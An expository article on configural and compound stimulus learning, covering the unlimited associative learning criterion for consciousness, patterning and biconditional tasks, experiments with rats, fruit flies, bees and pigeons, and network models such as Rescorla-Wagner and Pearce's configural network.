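# Configural and compound stimulus learning in deep neural networks

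## What the compound-stimulus criterion asks for

Configural learning is learning to treat a combination of features as a unit, which can predict something its parts do not. For example, a rat might learn that food follows a tone or a light presented alone, but not the two together. Psychologists call two or more distinguishable features that appear together as one signal a compound stimulus, and they use tasks like the rat's to test whether an animal learns about the compound itself or only about its parts. The rat's task has the same structure as the exclusive-or (XOR) problem in computer science, which the simplest artificial neural networks cannot solve but networks with an intermediate layer can.

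The problem also comes up in the study of consciousness. The neurobiologist Simona Ginsburg and the evolutionary theorist Eva Jablonka, with several colleagues, have made learning about new compound stimuli one part of a criterion for consciousness in animals. Artificial networks routinely learn about combinations of features, but whether they do so in the way the criterion requires depends on its exact wording, which differs between versions.

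### Conditioning

In classical conditioning, an animal repeatedly encounters a neutral stimulus, such as a buzzer, shortly before an outcome that matters to it, such as food. Food makes the animal salivate, and after enough pairings the buzzer does too. Textbooks call the buzzer the conditioned stimulus, the food the unconditioned stimulus, and the salivation in response to the buzzer the conditioned response. In operant conditioning, the animal's own action, such as pressing a lever, takes the place of the buzzer. *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning* (Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka, 2016) points out that animals learn from outcomes they did not expect, so closeness in time alone does not explain either kind of learning. Animals learn more when the gap between the outcome they expected and the one they got is larger. Learning theorists call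 this gap the prediction error.

Below, A+ means a trial on which the outcome follows stimulus A, and A- a trial on which nothing follows it. AB+ means a trial on which A and B appear together and the outcome follows.

Suppose an animal is trained repeatedly on AB+. On the elemental account, A and B each become associated with the outcome separately, and the response to the pair reflects the sum of the two associations. *Accounting for individual differences in human associative learning* gives the rule, from Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner's model of conditioning, as *V*(AB) = *V*(A) + *V*(B), where *V* is the strength of an association. On the configural account, the animal learns about AB as a single stimulus, and A alone need not produce a response. Durrieu, Wystrach and colleagues (2020), in *Fruit flies can learn non-elemental olfactory discriminations*, describe a middle position,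 the unique-cue theory, in which the animal perceives AB as A plus B plus an extra cue that only the pair has.

### Unlimited associative learning

To find where in evolution consciousness began, Ginsburg and Jablonka borrowed a method from research on the origin of life. Biologists largely agree on a list of capacities that together suffice for life, including a boundary, metabolism, growth and reproduction, although no definition of life satisfies everyone. The Hungarian chemist Tibor Gánti looked for a single trait that requires all of these capacities and proposed unlimited heredity, the capacity to form lineages that vary in open-ended ways. Such a trait is called a transition marker because researchers who find it can infer that the evolutionary transition in question is complete.

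The parallel case for consciousness has its clearest statement in a primer by Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*. Their marker is unlimited associative learning (UAL), which is associative learning so open-ended that no animal could live long enough to form all the associations open to it. Five features set it apart from more limited kinds:

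- The stimulus can be a compound of features, from one sense or from several.
- The stimulus can be new to the animal, with no built-in response and no history of reward attached to it.
- Learning can be second-order, so that a stimulus the animal has already learned about can teach it about another one.
- A gap can separate stimulus and outcome, so that the animal learns about something no longer present (trace conditioning).
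- The animal can quickly rewrite the value it attaches to a stimulus or an action when circumstances change.

The number of items on the list varies between publications. The 2016 paper had three conditions (compound, novel, second-order), while Zacks and Jablonka (2023), in *The evolutionary origins of the Global Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates*, give four capacities and include novelty in the compound one. The compound item comes first in every version. Birch and colleagues also hold that the five features form a natural cluster, meaning that the abilities share mechanisms and tend to develop, evolve and break down together.

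Birch and colleagues argue that UAL marks consciousness because it plausibly requires eight hallmarks which, they think, most researchers would accept as jointly sufficient for an experiencing subject. These are global accessibility of information across perception, memory and evaluation; binding of features into unified objects, along with differentiation; selective attention; intentionality, meaning the capacity to represent the world and one's own body; integration over time; an evaluative system; agency and embodiment; and registration of the difference between self and other. Birch and colleagues claim sufficiency only for living organisms under the actual laws of nature. They also treat UAL as a positive marker, so an animal that lacks it may still be conscious.

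Binding is the hallmark that compound stimulus learning is supposed to involve. A subject with binding perceives a blue box rather than just blueness and boxness. Birch and colleagues link compound learning to binding in one sentence, where they claim that constructing compound stimuli requires some basic form of binding and differentiation. Their table of hallmarks lists discrimination between complex patterns as the behavioural signature of binding. This is close to compound learning itself, so the evidence for the hallmark is nearly the same as the evidence for the criterion. The inference from compound learning to binding fails for any system that can discriminate complex patterns without combining features into objects.

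### Two wordings

Bronfman and colleagues set a strict criterion in 2016. The animal must learn the features of the compound "only as a whole, rather than separately". Having learned that a certain combination of colour, shape, texture and smell means food, it responds to that combination, but not to any of the features alone or to the same features in a different spatial or temporal arrangement.

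Four years later, Birch and colleagues required only that the conditioned stimulus *can* be a compound of discriminable features arranged in a pattern, such as a black-and-yellow buzzing object with a particular odour. The definition does not specify how the animal should treat the parts.

A learner that simply adds up its responses to separate features can satisfy the later wording but not the 2016 one. If the black and yellow buzzing object stings it, it will avoid that object afterwards. The conditioned stimulus was a compound of discriminable features, so the learner meets Birch and colleagues' criterion, read literally. It will also avoid, more weakly, anything black, anything yellow and anything that buzzes, which the 2016 wording rules out. Birch and colleagues surely want more than this, since elsewhere in the primer they speak of *discrimination* learning on compound stimuli. But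 that extra requirement depends on reading "arranged in a pattern" to mean that the arrangement must affect the response.

Pattern completion is a harder case, because Birch and colleagues regard it as part of compound learning in realistic conditions. An animal that completes patterns can glimpse a striped abdomen between leaves and react as it would to the whole wasp. This animal fails the 2016 criterion because it responds to a feature on its own. Bronfman and colleagues are unlikely to have intended this, since they cite work on the human hippocampus in which stored compound patterns are completed from partial input. Their wording fits an animal that has finished learning in a laboratory where the parts alone are never rewarded, but it does not fit an animal in the wild well.

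A system can also meet the 2016 wording but not the 2020 one. A device that stores an exact template of one mixture of smells and reacts to nothing else would satisfy the 2016 conditions on behaviour, because it ignores both the ingredients and other blends. But it has no access to the ingredients, and the 2020 wording requires discriminable features. Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025), in *Consciousness*, make this requirement explicit. They describe objects as unified totalities whose parts the perceiver can still discern. Someone perceiving an apple, for example, can still discern that it is red, round, smooth and fragrant, which would be impossible if these features were purely fused.

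Real animals fall between these cases. Durrieu and colleagues trained fruit flies on A+, B+, AB-, with odours as stimuli and electric shock as the outcome. After five rounds the flies preferred the mixture to either odour alone, so they had learned to treat it differently from its parts. But they preferred an unfamiliar odour to the mixture, so some of their aversion to A and B had carried over to AB. The flies do well under the 2020 wording, but they had not learned the mixture "only as a whole".

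The recent restatements do not settle what the criterion requires. Zacks and Jablonka, and Jablonka and Ginsburg, ask for discrimination among "differently organized", multi-featured stimuli, which seems to require sensitivity to arrangement. But the 2025 example is apples that differ in colour, form, texture and smell, which a learner can tell apart by their features without attending to organization. A test of the whole criterion should therefore record a system's response to the compound, to each part alone and to the same parts rearranged, because the wordings differ on which of these matter.

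### The task schedules

Experimenters use a few schedules to distinguish elemental from configural learners. The third column of the table gives the answer for a learner that assigns a weight to each feature, adds up the weights of the features present and responds when the total passes a threshold. These answers assume that the learner does not respond when no stimulus is present.

| Task | Schedule | Can a weighted sum with a threshold solve it? |
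|---|---|---|
| Simple discrimination | A+, B- | Yes |
| Feature-negative discrimination | A+, AB- | Yes: B counts against the outcome |
| Positive patterning | A-, B-, AB+ | Yes: the threshold lies above one feature and below two |
| Negative patterning | A+, B+, AB- | No |
| Biconditional discrimination | AB+, CD+, AC-, BD- | No |
| Structural discrimination (example, colours from left to right) | red-green+, green-blue+, blue-red+; green-red-, blue-green-, red-blue- | No |

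Positive patterning may not show configural learning, because the sum of the stimuli is enough to solve it. An animal that responds weakly to A, weakly to B and strongly to AB may only be adding the effects of A and B. *SSCC TD*, a paper on a computer model of conditioning, groups positive patterning with negative patterning and the biconditional task as a conditional discrimination, and is correct that no individual stimulus is enough to solve it.

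In the biconditional task, the two reinforced pairs together contain A, B, C and D once each, and so do the two unreinforced pairs. The two groups therefore have the same total weight, whatever the individual weights are, so the reinforced pairs cannot both lie above a threshold while the unreinforced pairs both lie below it. The same argument applies to the structural discrimination in the last row. Each colour appears once on the left and once on the right among the reinforced displays, and again among the unreinforced ones, so weights for features such as "red on the left" do not help.

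Bronfman and colleagues illustrate compound learning with a case they write as A-, B-, AB+, which is also how positive patterning is written. But by A- they mean that A comes with "negative reinforcement", evidently a punishment, while most of the literature means that nothing follows A. For example, in *Elemental and non-elemental olfactory learning in Drosophila*, Young, Wessnitzer and colleagues write positive patterning with the same letters, using the plus sign for an electric shock and the minus sign for its absence.

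The change of meaning makes the task harder. A learner that adds the effects of A and B passes ordinary positive patterning. In the 2016 version, A and B must each lower its expectations below neutral, so the two together lower them further when the task calls for a rise. The example is therefore a real test of configural learning under its intended meaning, but not in the usual notation.

Some training schedules can be solved with shortcuts. In patterning tasks, learners can use what *Fluid Abilities and Rule Learning*, a study of human learners, calls an opposites rule, where a pair predicts the reverse of what its single cues predict. No such rule works for a biconditional discrimination, where the learner has to find out what each pair means. But a poorly designed display can allow a shortcut even in that task. *Invariant visual object recognition and shape processing in rats* describes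 a first attempt to train rats on it, in which the experimenters overlaid the elements of each compound. Where the elements crossed, they formed new features unique to each compound, and a rat could use those features without combining the elements.

"Feature" is a relative term, a difficulty that no training schedule removes. According to *An exploration of error-driven learning in simple two-layer networks*, the tradition that began with Rescorla and Wagner never really discussed which percepts are basic enough to count as elements. Bronfman and colleagues grant that a compound at one level of the brain is a component at the next. In a network, the programmer decides what counts as an element. If the network has one input for A, one for B and a third that switches on only for the pair, it can solve negative patterning by adding up its weighted inputs.

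### Networks and XOR

An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed function, in the simplest case a threshold. Input units carry the stimulus and output units give the answer. A multilayer network has at least one layer of hidden units between the two, and a deep network has many. The weights start out random and are set by training. The training program presents an example, measures the error in the output, calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower that error, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. Repeating this procedure over many examples is called gradient descent.

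The resemblance to conditioning is more than loose. Take a network without hidden units whose output *V* is the plain weighted sum of its inputs *x*ᵢ. Let λ be the outcome that actually occurred, and let the error be ½(λ − *V*)². Gradient descent then changes each weight by

Δ*w*ᵢ = η(λ − *V*)*x*ᵢ

where η is a small number that sets the pace. Every stimulus present gains or loses in proportion to the prediction error. Apart from notation, and with all stimuli equally noticeable, this is Rescorla and Wagner's rule.

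XOR, short for "exclusive or", is the rule "one or the other but not both". The answer is no when neither A nor B is present, yes for A alone, yes for B alone and no for both. Negative patterning supplies the last three cases, and the interval between trials, with no stimulus and no outcome, supplies the first, so the two problems are the same. A network without hidden units fails because weights large enough for A and B to reach the threshold separately will also carry the pair over it.

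One hidden unit is enough to fix this. If a unit *h* switches on only when A and B are both present, and the output is A + B − 2*h*, the four cases give 0, 1, 1, 0. The unit *h* is a conjunction unit, meaning that it responds to a particular combination but not to its parts alone. It is the closest thing in a network to the AB that configural theorists posit.

### Three demands in one word

A system that learns negative patterning responds differently to a conjunction of features than to each feature alone. The word "compound" also covers two abilities that this task does not test: distinguishing different arrangements of the same features, and tracking which features belong to which object when several objects are present.

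The unit *h* cannot distinguish different arrangements of the same elements. If A is red and B is green, *h* switches on equally whether red is to the left or right of green, so the learner must also register place or order. With only one pair of mirror-image displays, the learner could still rely on a single position-specific feature, such as red on the left. Ruling that out requires a balanced set of displays like the one in the table.

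Feature binding, or keeping features with their objects, is a separate problem. A scene with a red square and a green circle contains the same colours and shapes as a scene with a green square and a red circle. Suppose a network has a conjunction unit for every pairing of colour and shape, and each unit turns on when its two features appear anywhere in the scene. All four units (red and square, red and circle, green and square, green and circle) would then turn on for both scenes, so the network could not distinguish them.

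Having a separate unit for every combination at every place would require 100,000 units for just ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures at a hundred positions. UAL also requires learning about combinations the animal has never encountered, so the units would have to exist in advance.

The 2016 wording requires sensitivity to the conjunction, since the parts alone must not produce the response, and to the arrangement, since a recombination must not produce it either. The 2020 wording requires sensitivity to arrangement if read generously. Neither mentions several objects. The hallmark of binding does concern objects, but its standard example is one blue box, and with only one object in view, "there is blue and there is a box" and "there is a blue box" are equivalent.

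Bronfman and colleagues come closer to the third demand when they write that UAL must rely on mechanisms for discriminating compounds that differ in their "specific conjunction of underlying features", as do Birch and colleagues when they say that attention picks out compound stimuli from the background. Animals in the wild seldom encounter only one object at a time, so to learn about compounds they presumably have to track which features belong to which object. But the test does not include this requirement, and a network could pass every schedule in the table without representing objects at all.

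## Experiments on compound learning in animals

Rats, pigeons, honeybees and fruit flies can all learn negative patterning, in which an outcome follows stimulus A or stimulus B alone but not the two together. Most learn it slowly. Researchers have compared how long animals take to learn different training schedules, changed the stimuli after training to test what the animals had learned, and damaged or blocked parts of the brain to find out which ones the learning depends on.

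### Patterning in rats

*Transient Decline in Hippocampal Theta Activity during the Acquisition Process* describes an experiment in which rats learned to press a lever for food pellets and then received 120 trials per session. Pressing earned food on the 60 trials with a tone or a light alone, but not on the 60 trials with both together. Each stimulus lasted ten seconds or until the rat pressed, with 20 to 40 seconds between trials. Six rats learned this task, while six others learned a simple discrimination for comparison.

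Rats need many sessions to learn to respond to A and B alone but not to the pair AB. In *When is the Rat Retrosplenial Cortex Required for Stimulus Integration?*, rats first learned to press when A or B was presented alone, and by the fourth day they pressed about equally for both. The experimenters then added unrewarded trials with the pair. They scored each rat by subtracting its responses to the pair from its responses to the single stimuli, and the scores rose gradually over eight blocks of three sessions. The elemental account predicts a slow start, because a rat that expects food from A and from B should at first expect even more from AB. But it can't explain how the rats later learn to withhold their responses to the pair.

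Even so, a rat could solve this task without learning anything about that particular tone and light. Food follows either stimulus alone but never both together, so the rat could respond based on how many stimuli are present.

In *Negative patterning is easier than a biconditional discrimination*, Harris, Livesey and colleagues (2008) gave one group of rats negative and positive patterning mixed together: A+, B+, AB-, C-, D-, CD+. Food followed two of the four single stimuli and one of the two pairs, so the shortcut of counting stimuli did not help. A second group learned a biconditional discrimination with the same four stimuli: AB+, CD+, AC-, BD-. Training lasted 50 days, and the measured response was approach to the food tray.

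The first group learned positive patterning much faster than negative patterning. It also learned negative patterning better than the second group learned the biconditional task, even though it had to learn another problem at the same time.

Positive patterning is the easiest of the three tasks, as expected, because it has an elemental solution. A weighted sum with a threshold can't solve either of the other two, so the difference in difficulty between them needs another explanation. A plausible one is that the biconditional task requires more learning. In negative patterning, A and B each signal food, and the rat has to learn one exception. In the biconditional task, no single stimulus predicts the outcome, and every pair shares an element with both of the pairs that have the opposite outcome. Calling both tasks "configural" hides this difference, and a model of animal learning has to reproduce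 the order of difficulty as well as the final answers.

### Odour mixtures in fruit flies

For years fruit flies appeared unable to learn negative patterning. Young and colleagues had tried and failed to train them on it, and MaBouDi, Shimazaki and colleagues (2017) still described flies as incapable of it in *Olfactory learning without the mushroom bodies*. Three years later, Durrieu and colleagues found that flies could learn it, apparently because they trained them for longer.

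Odour A was 3-octanol and odour B was 4-methylcyclohexanol. In each training cycle the flies smelled A, B and the mixture for a minute each, and they received twelve electric shocks during A and twelve during B, but none during the mixture. The experimenters then put them in a T-shaped maze with a punished odour in one arm and the mixture in the other. After a minute they counted the flies in each arm and calculated

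(flies in the mixture arm − flies in the punished arm) / all flies

This score is biased because untrained flies dislike both odours and dislike the mixture even more. Durrieu and colleagues therefore matched each trained group of about 30 flies with a control group of the same size. The control group got the same odours and shocks but never at the same time, so it could not associate them. They subtracted the control group's score from the trained group's score to isolate the effect of learning.

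After one training cycle, the flies preferred the punished odours to the harmless mixture, as expected if they add together their learned aversions to the two odours. After five cycles, they preferred the mixture. Each result comes from 36 repetitions. With a different pair of odours, the flies showed no preference after one cycle and chose the mixture after five. On a simple discrimination (A+, B-), they did no better after five cycles than after one, so the extra training did not improve their performance on every task.

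The trained flies preferred an unfamiliar odour, C, to the mixture, which helps to rule out an elemental explanation. Let *V* be a fly's learned aversion to an odour, and suppose that aversions add up. If the fly prefers AB to A, then *V*(A) + *V*(B) < *V*(A), so *V*(B) must be negative. It also prefers AB to B, so *V*(A) must be negative too. The fly should then prefer the mixture to C, about which it has learned nothing, but the flies chose C. This result also counts against the explanation that the flies merely learned that stronger smells are safe, because the mixture contained both odours at full strength.

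The aversion to the mixture was weaker after five cycles than after one. It did not weaken in this way with training on A+, AB-, which a fly can solve elementally by treating B as a sign of safety. Durrieu and colleagues conclude that experience shifts flies along a continuum from elemental towards configural processing, and they cite similar effects of long training in honeybees. The contrast between the two schedules suggests that flies make this shift only when the task requires it.

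None of this shows where in the fly a mixture first produces activity that its components do not. A single smell receptor neuron can respond to several chemicals, and its response levels off as the concentration rises, so a mixture's effect on the receptors need not equal the sum of its components' effects. The receptor neurons send their signals to the antennal lobe, the insect brain's first centre for smell. According to recordings that Durrieu and colleagues cite, the activity a mixture produces there partly resembles that of its components and is partly unique to the mixture. If these early stages already supply an extra cue for AB, the rest of the brain could solve negative patterning by adding up weights. The fly would then behave like a configural learner even though its learning mechanism was elemental.

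### Honeybees and the mushroom bodies

This early processing does not seem to be enough, at least in honeybees. A bee sticks out its proboscis, or tongue, when it tastes sugar, and after training it does the same for an odour that predicts sugar. Bees can learn negative patterning with this procedure. Durrieu and colleagues and MaBouDi and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment in which researchers used drugs to block the mushroom bodies, a pair of structures that insects use for learning and memory. The bees still learned simple odour discriminations but failed both negative and positive patterning.

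The experiment traced the failure to a group of neurons that feed inhibition back into the mushroom bodies. This inhibition keeps most mushroom-body cells silent at any moment, which helps flies tell similar odours apart. Durrieu and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that the inhibition also changes over training and gradually separates the fly's response to AB from its responses to A and B.

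Blocking the same feedback in bees disrupts reversal learning, where the rewarded and unrewarded odours are swapped, and flies also need the equivalent neurons for reversal. This is modest support for Birch and colleagues' view that the components of UAL share mechanisms, since reversal tests whether learned values can be rewritten. However, two abilities can depend on the same inhibitory neurons for unrelated reasons.

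MaBouDi and colleagues simulated the route that bypasses a bee's mushroom bodies to find out what the bee could learn without them. In their model, 36 types of receptor neuron feed the antennal lobe, whose 36 output neurons all connect to a single decision neuron in the lateral horn. As the model encounters odours, inhibitory neurons in the lobe adjust their connections so that the patterns of activity produced by different odours become less similar. A reward signal then changes the connections within the lobe and to the decision neuron.

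The model learned simple discriminations and positive patterning, and it applied positive patterning to new odours. It did not learn negative patterning, even though A and B together activated some output neurons that neither odour activated alone. This mixture-specific signal was evidently too weak, or the model's learning rule could not exploit it. A larger model or another rule might do better, so the failure does not prove that bees need mushroom bodies for negative patterning. Still, the model suggests that the two patterning tasks differ in kind, since one circuit can learn the first and not the second. The drug experiment does not show this difference, because the real bees failed positive patterning too. Either bees do not solve that task by adding, or the route that bypasses the mushroom bodies is less capable than the model. The model's success with new odours is also a reason for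 caution about the UAL criterion, because a system can respond correctly to novel compounds, and even transfer what it has learned to others, without any configural learning.

### The worm

Durrieu and colleagues list other forms of non-elemental learning in insects, including biconditional discrimination in cockroaches and a feature-negative task with stimuli from two senses in hawkmoths. Bronfman and colleagues needed to know which animals lack the ability, because they use it to decide which animals are conscious. They argue that the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is not capable of unlimited associative learning (UAL).

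Bronfman and colleagues' reason is that the worm "has never been shown to be able to learn in a non-elemental manner". They then add that it can only associate each feature of a compound with the outcome separately, which does not follow from a lack of evidence. A researcher who stopped training fruit flies after one cycle, for example, would have concluded that flies add up their aversions, and the published record supported that conclusion until 2020. The quoted claim about worms summarizes the experiments done by 2016, and its strength depends on how thorough they were. To show that worms cannot learn non-elementally, someone would have to train them at length on a schedule with no elemental solution, using cues that they can certainly detect, and find no sign of learning.

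### The same features in different pairings

George and Pearce (2003), in *Discrimination of structure*, trained pigeons to discriminate between displays that contained the same features, unlike A and AB in negative patterning. For example, food might follow vertical green bars beside horizontal red bars, but not horizontal green bars beside vertical red bars. Both displays contain the same two colours and two orientations, and differ only in which colour is paired with which orientation. The pigeons learned the discrimination in all three experiments.

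A pigeon might do this by storing each display as a template and comparing new displays with it, or by representing combinations of features, such as green with vertical. George and Pearce separated these explanations by rotating the displays 90 degrees. This makes the food display's vertical green bars horizontal and its horizontal red bars vertical, so it has the same pairings of color and orientation as the display that meant no food. A bird using templates should still treat a rotated display like the original. A bird using combinations should treat it as a signal for the opposite outcome, and this is how the pigeons responded.

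The rotation also helps rule out a shortcut that affects structural tasks with few displays. If green always appeared on the left, a pigeon could have learned that vertical bars on the left mean food, without attending to colour. Turning the display puts one set of bars above the other, so a rule about the left-hand side no longer applies and gives the bird no reason to reverse its response.

Success on this task shows more than success at patterning because a simple conjunction unit, which turns on whenever green and vertical both appear somewhere, would turn on for both of George and Pearce's displays. The pigeon has to register that green and vertical occur *in the same place*, which takes a form of feature binding. This is the same problem as that of the red square and the green circle, with orientation instead of shape.

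This learning is still limited, because a pigeon trained on these displays needs detectors for only four combinations, which it could have acquired during training. UAL requires an animal to cope with combinations it has never encountered.

Other experiments suggest that pigeons do not routinely bind features. In one, reviewed in *Evidence for object–place binding in pigeons in a sequence-learning procedure* (Blaisdell and Schroeder, 2022), Lazareva and Wasserman showed pigeons two displays in succession, each with several coloured bars. The birds learned to peck one key if the displays were the same and another if the bars had changed in colour, orientation and location. On test trials the bars only swapped features, so that a red horizontal bar and a yellow vertical bar became a yellow horizontal bar and a red vertical one. The pigeons responded as if nothing had changed, whereas people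 given the same training noticed the swaps.

Blaisdell and Schroeder point out a weakness in this test. All three features changed together, so the pigeons could learn the original task by watching only one of them, and training did not require them to bind the features.

They designed their own experiments to encourage pigeons to bind objects to places. Twelve pigeons pecked at objects that appeared one at a time in four places on a touchscreen, and occasionally received food. For some birds, both the objects and the places followed a fixed order. A bird that had bound each object to its place should slow down much more when an object appeared in the wrong place than when an object and its usual place appeared together out of order. These birds showed evidence of such binding. In a second experiment, each object always appeared in the same place, but the pigeons bound the two only if the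 order of the sequence was also fixed.

Blaisdell and Schroeder call their results the first demonstrations of strong and lasting feature binding in pigeons, which seems to overlook George and Pearce. Blaisdell and Schroeder's task also showed only one object on the screen at a time, so the birds did not have to keep the features of several objects apart. But their results fit the other findings in that pigeons bind features when the training makes binding useful, and otherwise may not.

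In the 1930s Isadore Krechevsky trained rats to tell rows of small squares from columns. Afterwards, rats that had learned to choose rows usually preferred continuous horizontal lines to the rows, so they had apparently grouped the squares into lines. Rats that had learned to tell the rows or columns from an X made of fewer squares did not show this preference. *Invariant visual object recognition and shape processing in rats* suggests that these rats did not need to group the squares because they could solve the task using overall brightness.

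### Damage to the hippocampus

Bronfman and colleagues cite experiments as evidence that vertebrates need the hippocampus, a part of the brain with a large role in memory, for non-elemental learning. This claim is too broad if it covers all such learning. In *Intact negative patterning in rats*, negative patterning was unaffected by damage to the fornix, a large bundle of fibres that connects the hippocampus with other regions, or to the nearby perirhinal and postrhinal cortex. The damage did affect later tests of memory for objects and places. Damage to the retrosplenial cortex, another region linked with the hippocampus, also had no significant effect on negative patterning in the experiment that followed rats over eight blocks.

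Aggleton, Sanderson and Pearce (2007), in *Structural learning and the hippocampus*, propose a narrower role for the hippocampus. They argue that it is vital for learning how elements relate to each other in space or time, but that other configural learning does not require it. Rats with hippocampal damage had trouble relearning problems in which the spatial arrangement mattered, but they were not impaired on the biconditional task or on transverse patterning, in which A is rewarded over B, B over C, and C over A. Their argument agrees with *The importance of the rat hippocampus for learning* (Sanderson, Pearce and colleagues, 2006), which had linked the hippocampus to learning the structure of visual arrays.

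In *Association rules for rat spatial learning* (2013), Albasser, Dumont and colleagues had rats dig for food, with the correct choice depending on the context. Rats with hippocampal damage learned this biconditional task about as well as other rats when nearby cues indicated the context, but did badly when the cues were distant features of the room. They also had difficulty telling two locations apart when they approached each from two directions, which changes how the landmarks look.

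The division has exceptions. Hippocampal damage has also slowed rats' learning of negative patterning and, to a lesser extent, a biconditional task, although the rats still made progress on both. Some of this slowing may reflect a general increase in lever pressing rather than a problem with learning about compounds, because negative patterning requires rats to withhold presses. Aggleton and colleagues acknowledge that few studies test their proposal rigorously, because animals and people can often solve supposedly structural tasks in other ways.

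If they are right, though, an animal could pass negative patterning and the biconditional task without being able to learn an arrangement. The two abilities would be separate in the brain, and evidence for one would be poor evidence for the other. This is a problem for UAL, in which a compound is meant to be an organized whole, because much of the evidence for compound learning comes from odour mixtures, which have no spatial arrangement.

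### What success leaves open

An animal that solves negative patterning might detect an extra cue that only the pair produces, store the pair as a unit, or perceive A and B differently when they occur together. All three mechanisms can produce the same choices on A+, B+ and AB- trials. Researchers need further tests to distinguish them, such as the unfamiliar odour in the fly experiment or the rotated display in the pigeon experiment. Even these tests narrow down the mechanism without identifying it.

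Animals also do not necessarily use the parts of a display that the experimenter intends. The psychologist Karl Lashley trained rats to jump towards one of two shapes and then covered parts of them. Most of the rats were reacting to a fragment, usually the lower or inner edge. Overlapping cues make this problem worse because they create new features where they cross, as in the first attempt to train rats on a biconditional display. George and Pearce avoided crossings by placing the bars side by side.

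The best-known configural task, negative patterning, also does not fit the 2016 wording of the UAL criterion, which rules out responses to single features. In negative patterning the animal learns to respond to the features when they appear alone, so success cannot show that it has learned about them "only as a whole". Positive patterning fits the wording, but an animal can solve it by adding up the effects of the separate features. The biconditional task is a better test if the experimenter afterwards presents A, B, C and D singly to see whether the animal ignores them. The experimenter would also have to rearrange the elements, but a tone played together with a light has no arrangement to change.

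## Network models built to explain animal compound learning

An animal's choices rarely reveal how it learned about a compound, so psychologists have written small network models that specify possible mechanisms. The models differ in what they add to a simple sum of associations. In some, the theorist supplies a unit for each combination of stimuli, while in others the network has to learn it during training. The models also make exact predictions where the definitions of unlimited associative learning (UAL) are vague, such as how strongly a learner that has only encountered A and B together should respond to A alone.

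### Rescorla and Wagner's rule and the unique cue

In full, the rule that Rescorla and Wagner published in 1972 is

Δ*V*(A) = α(A) β (λ − Σ*V*)

The term in brackets is the prediction error, where λ is usually 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it does not. α(A) reflects how noticeable A is, and β is a learning rate that depends on the outcome.

To see why the rule fails negative patterning, suppose that A+, B+ and AB- trials are equally frequent, that β is the same on all of them, and that A and B both have strength *v*. An A+ trial raises A in proportion to 1 − *v*, and an AB- trial lowers it in proportion to 2*v*. These changes cancel when 1 − *v* = 2*v*, so *v* settles at 1/3. The model then responds to A or B alone with a strength of 1/3 and to the pair with 2/3, even though the pair is the only stimulus that is not reinforced. Further training does not correct this.

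Wagner and Rescorla's remedy was to add a unique cue, here called X, which only the pair produces. In the notation of *SSCC TD*, the task becomes A+, B+, ABX-. If the outcome has a value of 1, the solution is a weight of 1 for A, 1 for B and −2 for X. Each stimulus alone then predicts 1, and the pair predicts 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

The model reaches this solution gradually. A and B gain strength on their own trials, so the pair at first produces a large response. The AB- trials then reduce the strengths of A, B and X together. A and B recover whenever they appear alone, but X does not, and its strength keeps falling until it cancels the other two. X does the same job as the conjunction unit *h* in the XOR network, which also had a weight of −2, but Wagner and Rescorla built X into the model instead of having it emerge through training.

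The biconditional task (AB+, CD+, AC-, BD-) needs four unique cues, one for each pair. *The representation of stimulus conjunction in theories of associative learning* (George, 2020) says that the single stimuli should acquire little strength in this task and that most of the learning should be about the unique cues. If all the cues are equally noticeable and start with zero strength, A, B, C and D each end at 0.2. The unique cues for the reinforced pairs end at 0.6 and those for the unreinforced pairs at −0.4. AB then gives 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.6 = 1, and AC gives 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.

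*SSCC TD* extends the idea of unique cues to stimuli that follow one another. The model can form a unique cue from a stimulus that is present and the memory trace of one that has ended, so it can learn about a compound whose parts never occur at the same time.

### Pearce's configural network

John Pearce, a psychologist at Cardiff University, took the opposite approach in a theory of 1987, which he recast as a network in 1994. Single stimuli never form associations of their own within a compound. The network handles each trial as follows:

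1. Each feature of the display switches on an input unit.
2. The input units feed a layer of configural units, with one unit for each pattern the animal has met. The unit for the present pattern switches on fully, and a new pattern recruits a new unit.
3. Units for other patterns switch on partly, depending on how similar those patterns are to the present one.
4. The output is the sum of the configural units' strengths, each multiplied by how active the unit is.
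5. After the outcome, only the fully active unit changes its strength, in proportion to the prediction error.

The similarity of two patterns depends on the number of features they share, *n*c, and the number in each pattern, *n*₁ and *n*₂:

*S* = *n*c² / (*n*₁ × *n*₂)

A and AB share one feature, so their similarity is 1² / (1 × 2) = 1/2. A and B share none, so theirs is 0. The context can count as a feature too. For example, *Super and deepened-extinction in human predictive learning* assigns one configural unit to cue A in one context and another to the pair AB in a second context.

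In negative patterning, the unit for A must counter the inhibition that reaches it from the unit for AB, and the other way round. Let *E* be the strength of a configural unit. The network has solved the task when

*E*(A) + ½*E*(AB) = 1

*E*(B) + ½*E*(AB) = 1

*E*(AB) + ½*E*(A) + ½*E*(B) = 0

The solution is 2 for the A unit, 2 for the B unit and −2 for the AB unit. A or B alone then gives 2 − 1 = 1, and the two together give −2 + 1 + 1 = 0.

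Both models eventually respond correctly, but their responses differ during training. In the unique-cue model, the response to AB at first exceeds the response to A, because the strengths of A and B add up. In Pearce's network it never does, because AB receives only half of the strength learned for A and half of that learned for B. Durrieu and colleagues' results with fruit flies favour the unique-cue model on this point, because after one training cycle the flies avoided the mixture more than either punished odour.

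Neither model reproduces the order of difficulty that Harris and colleagues found in rats, which learned negative patterning better than the biconditional task. The unique-cue model needs about five times as many rounds of trials to get halfway to the correct difference in responding on negative patterning as on the biconditional task, and Pearce's network needs about twice as many. These figures assume that all stimuli, including the unique cues, are equally noticeable, and that learning is gradual and equally fast on rewarded and unrewarded trials. Both models are slower on negative patterning because the single stimuli favour the wrong answer, which takes a long time to overcome, whereas in the biconditional task they favour neither answer.

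### What happens to the parts

After AB+ training alone, the AB unit in Pearce's network has a strength of 1. A activates that unit halfway, so A alone produces a response of 1/2. The network therefore does not meet Bronfman and colleagues' 2016 criterion, which allows no response to the separate features. Yet it has literally learned about the compound "only as a whole", because only AB has an association and the response to A comes from its resemblance to AB.

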